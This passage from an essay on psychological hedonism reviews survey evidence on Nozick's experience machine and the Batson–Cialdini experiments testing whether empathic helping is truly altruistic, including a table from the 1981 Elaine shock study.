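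The encyclopedia's objection is that Rowland's questionnaire didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, so a hedonist would have had to tick one at random. But then about half the hedonists should have ticked the machine, and only eight people did. Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Together, the two surveys suggest that many people value both pleasure and reality, and would accept less of one for enough of the other.

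In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that would give people pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. While 29 per cent of people favoured the machine, 53 per cent favoured the pill. Many people evidently like the idea of much more pleasure, as long as they don't have to give up everything else to get it.

Nobody who answered these surveys faced a real machine, and the philosopher Basil Smith argued that people can't know how they would respond if they did. The encyclopedia replies that calm answers are better evidence about what is good for us. That may be so, but on the question of what people pursue, Smith is surely right. The Boris case is even further from a real choice, because people were only advising him. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a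 stranger to enter it. The patients who could stimulate their own brains had something a little like Nozick's machine, but they were ill, and their stimulators left them in the real world.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

Experiments on helping come closer to real choices, because the volunteers believe that someone needs their help. Hedonists can easily explain kindness, since helping feels good and watching someone suffer feels bad. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) traces this view to La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the opposing *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that people who feel sympathy or compassion for someone in need want that person to be better off as an end in itself.

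Daniel Batson tested this by varying how easily people could walk away. If a woman helps a suffering stranger only because the sight upsets her, she should help less often when she can leave, because leaving is an easier way to feel better. If she wants the stranger to stop suffering, leaving does not achieve that.

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine receive what they thought were electric shocks. Elaine, who was really an actress on videotape, found the shocks very unpleasant, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while the others would have to watch them all. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either very like her own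 or very different. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks:

| | Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 2 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Hard to leave | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most students left if they could, which suggests that they mainly wanted to stop watching. When she seemed similar, nearly all of them offered to take the shocks even when they could leave. The groups were very small, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that researchers have run more than half a dozen experiments with this logic. It also reports that people who feel little empathy consistently help less when they can easily leave.

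### Sadness, joy and oneness

Leaving the room might not be enough to make an empathic person feel better. In 1987 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In one of their experiments, volunteers took a placebo that they believed would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they thought helping couldn't cheer them up. The volunteers who felt more empathy no longer helped more than those who felt less.

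Later experiments were mostly evidence against this explanation. In 1989 Batson's group told some volunteers that they would soon watch a film that would put them in a good mood. They did not need to help in order to cheer up, but those who felt a lot of empathy still helped. In 1990 John Dovidio and his colleagues described a student with two problems and made volunteers feel empathy about only one of them. The empathy made people more willing to help with that problem but not with the other, although helping with either should have cheered them up.

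People might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. In 1991 Batson's group told some volunteers that they would never find out whether their help had worked. This discouraged people who felt little empathy, but not people who felt a lot.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, accepted that Batson had argued well against each of these explanations individually, but objected that different selfish motives may operate in different experiments, so ruling out guilt in one and sadness in another doesn't rule out selfishness in both. They also proposed a new explanation, *oneness*. When people feel close to someone or imagine her point of view, they come to see part of themselves in her, so they are partly helping themselves when they help her.

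In their first study, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They rated their feelings and said how much help they would give, from none, to handing over a guide to apartments, to having the person come to stay. Students who felt more empathic concern offered more help, but in all three studies this connection disappeared once the researchers controlled for oneness.

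Empathy and oneness tend to occur together, so this kind of analysis can attribute helping to whichever one the researchers measure better. The students' offers of help were also hypothetical. Batson's group replied in 1997 with experiments in which empathy for a stranger increased helping and oneness couldn't explain the increase. In 2002 Jon Maner, Cialdini and their colleagues again found no effect of empathic concern on helping after controlling for oneness and unhappy feelings. The two groups have not reached agreement.

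Oneness would in any case do little to support psychological hedonism. A student who feels at one with her evicted sister still knows that her sister is the one who needs a home. If she takes her sister in because she sees her as part of herself, she is trying to house her sister rather than to feel good, whether or not that counts as selfish.

A more direct hedonist explanation is that people help because they expect painful memories if they don't. Batson's volunteers would still remember Elaine after they stopped watching her. In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this explanation by leading some volunteers to believe that they would soon forget about a person in need. If people help only to avoid painful memories, these volunteers should have helped less. Those who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help, though some may have doubted that they would forget.
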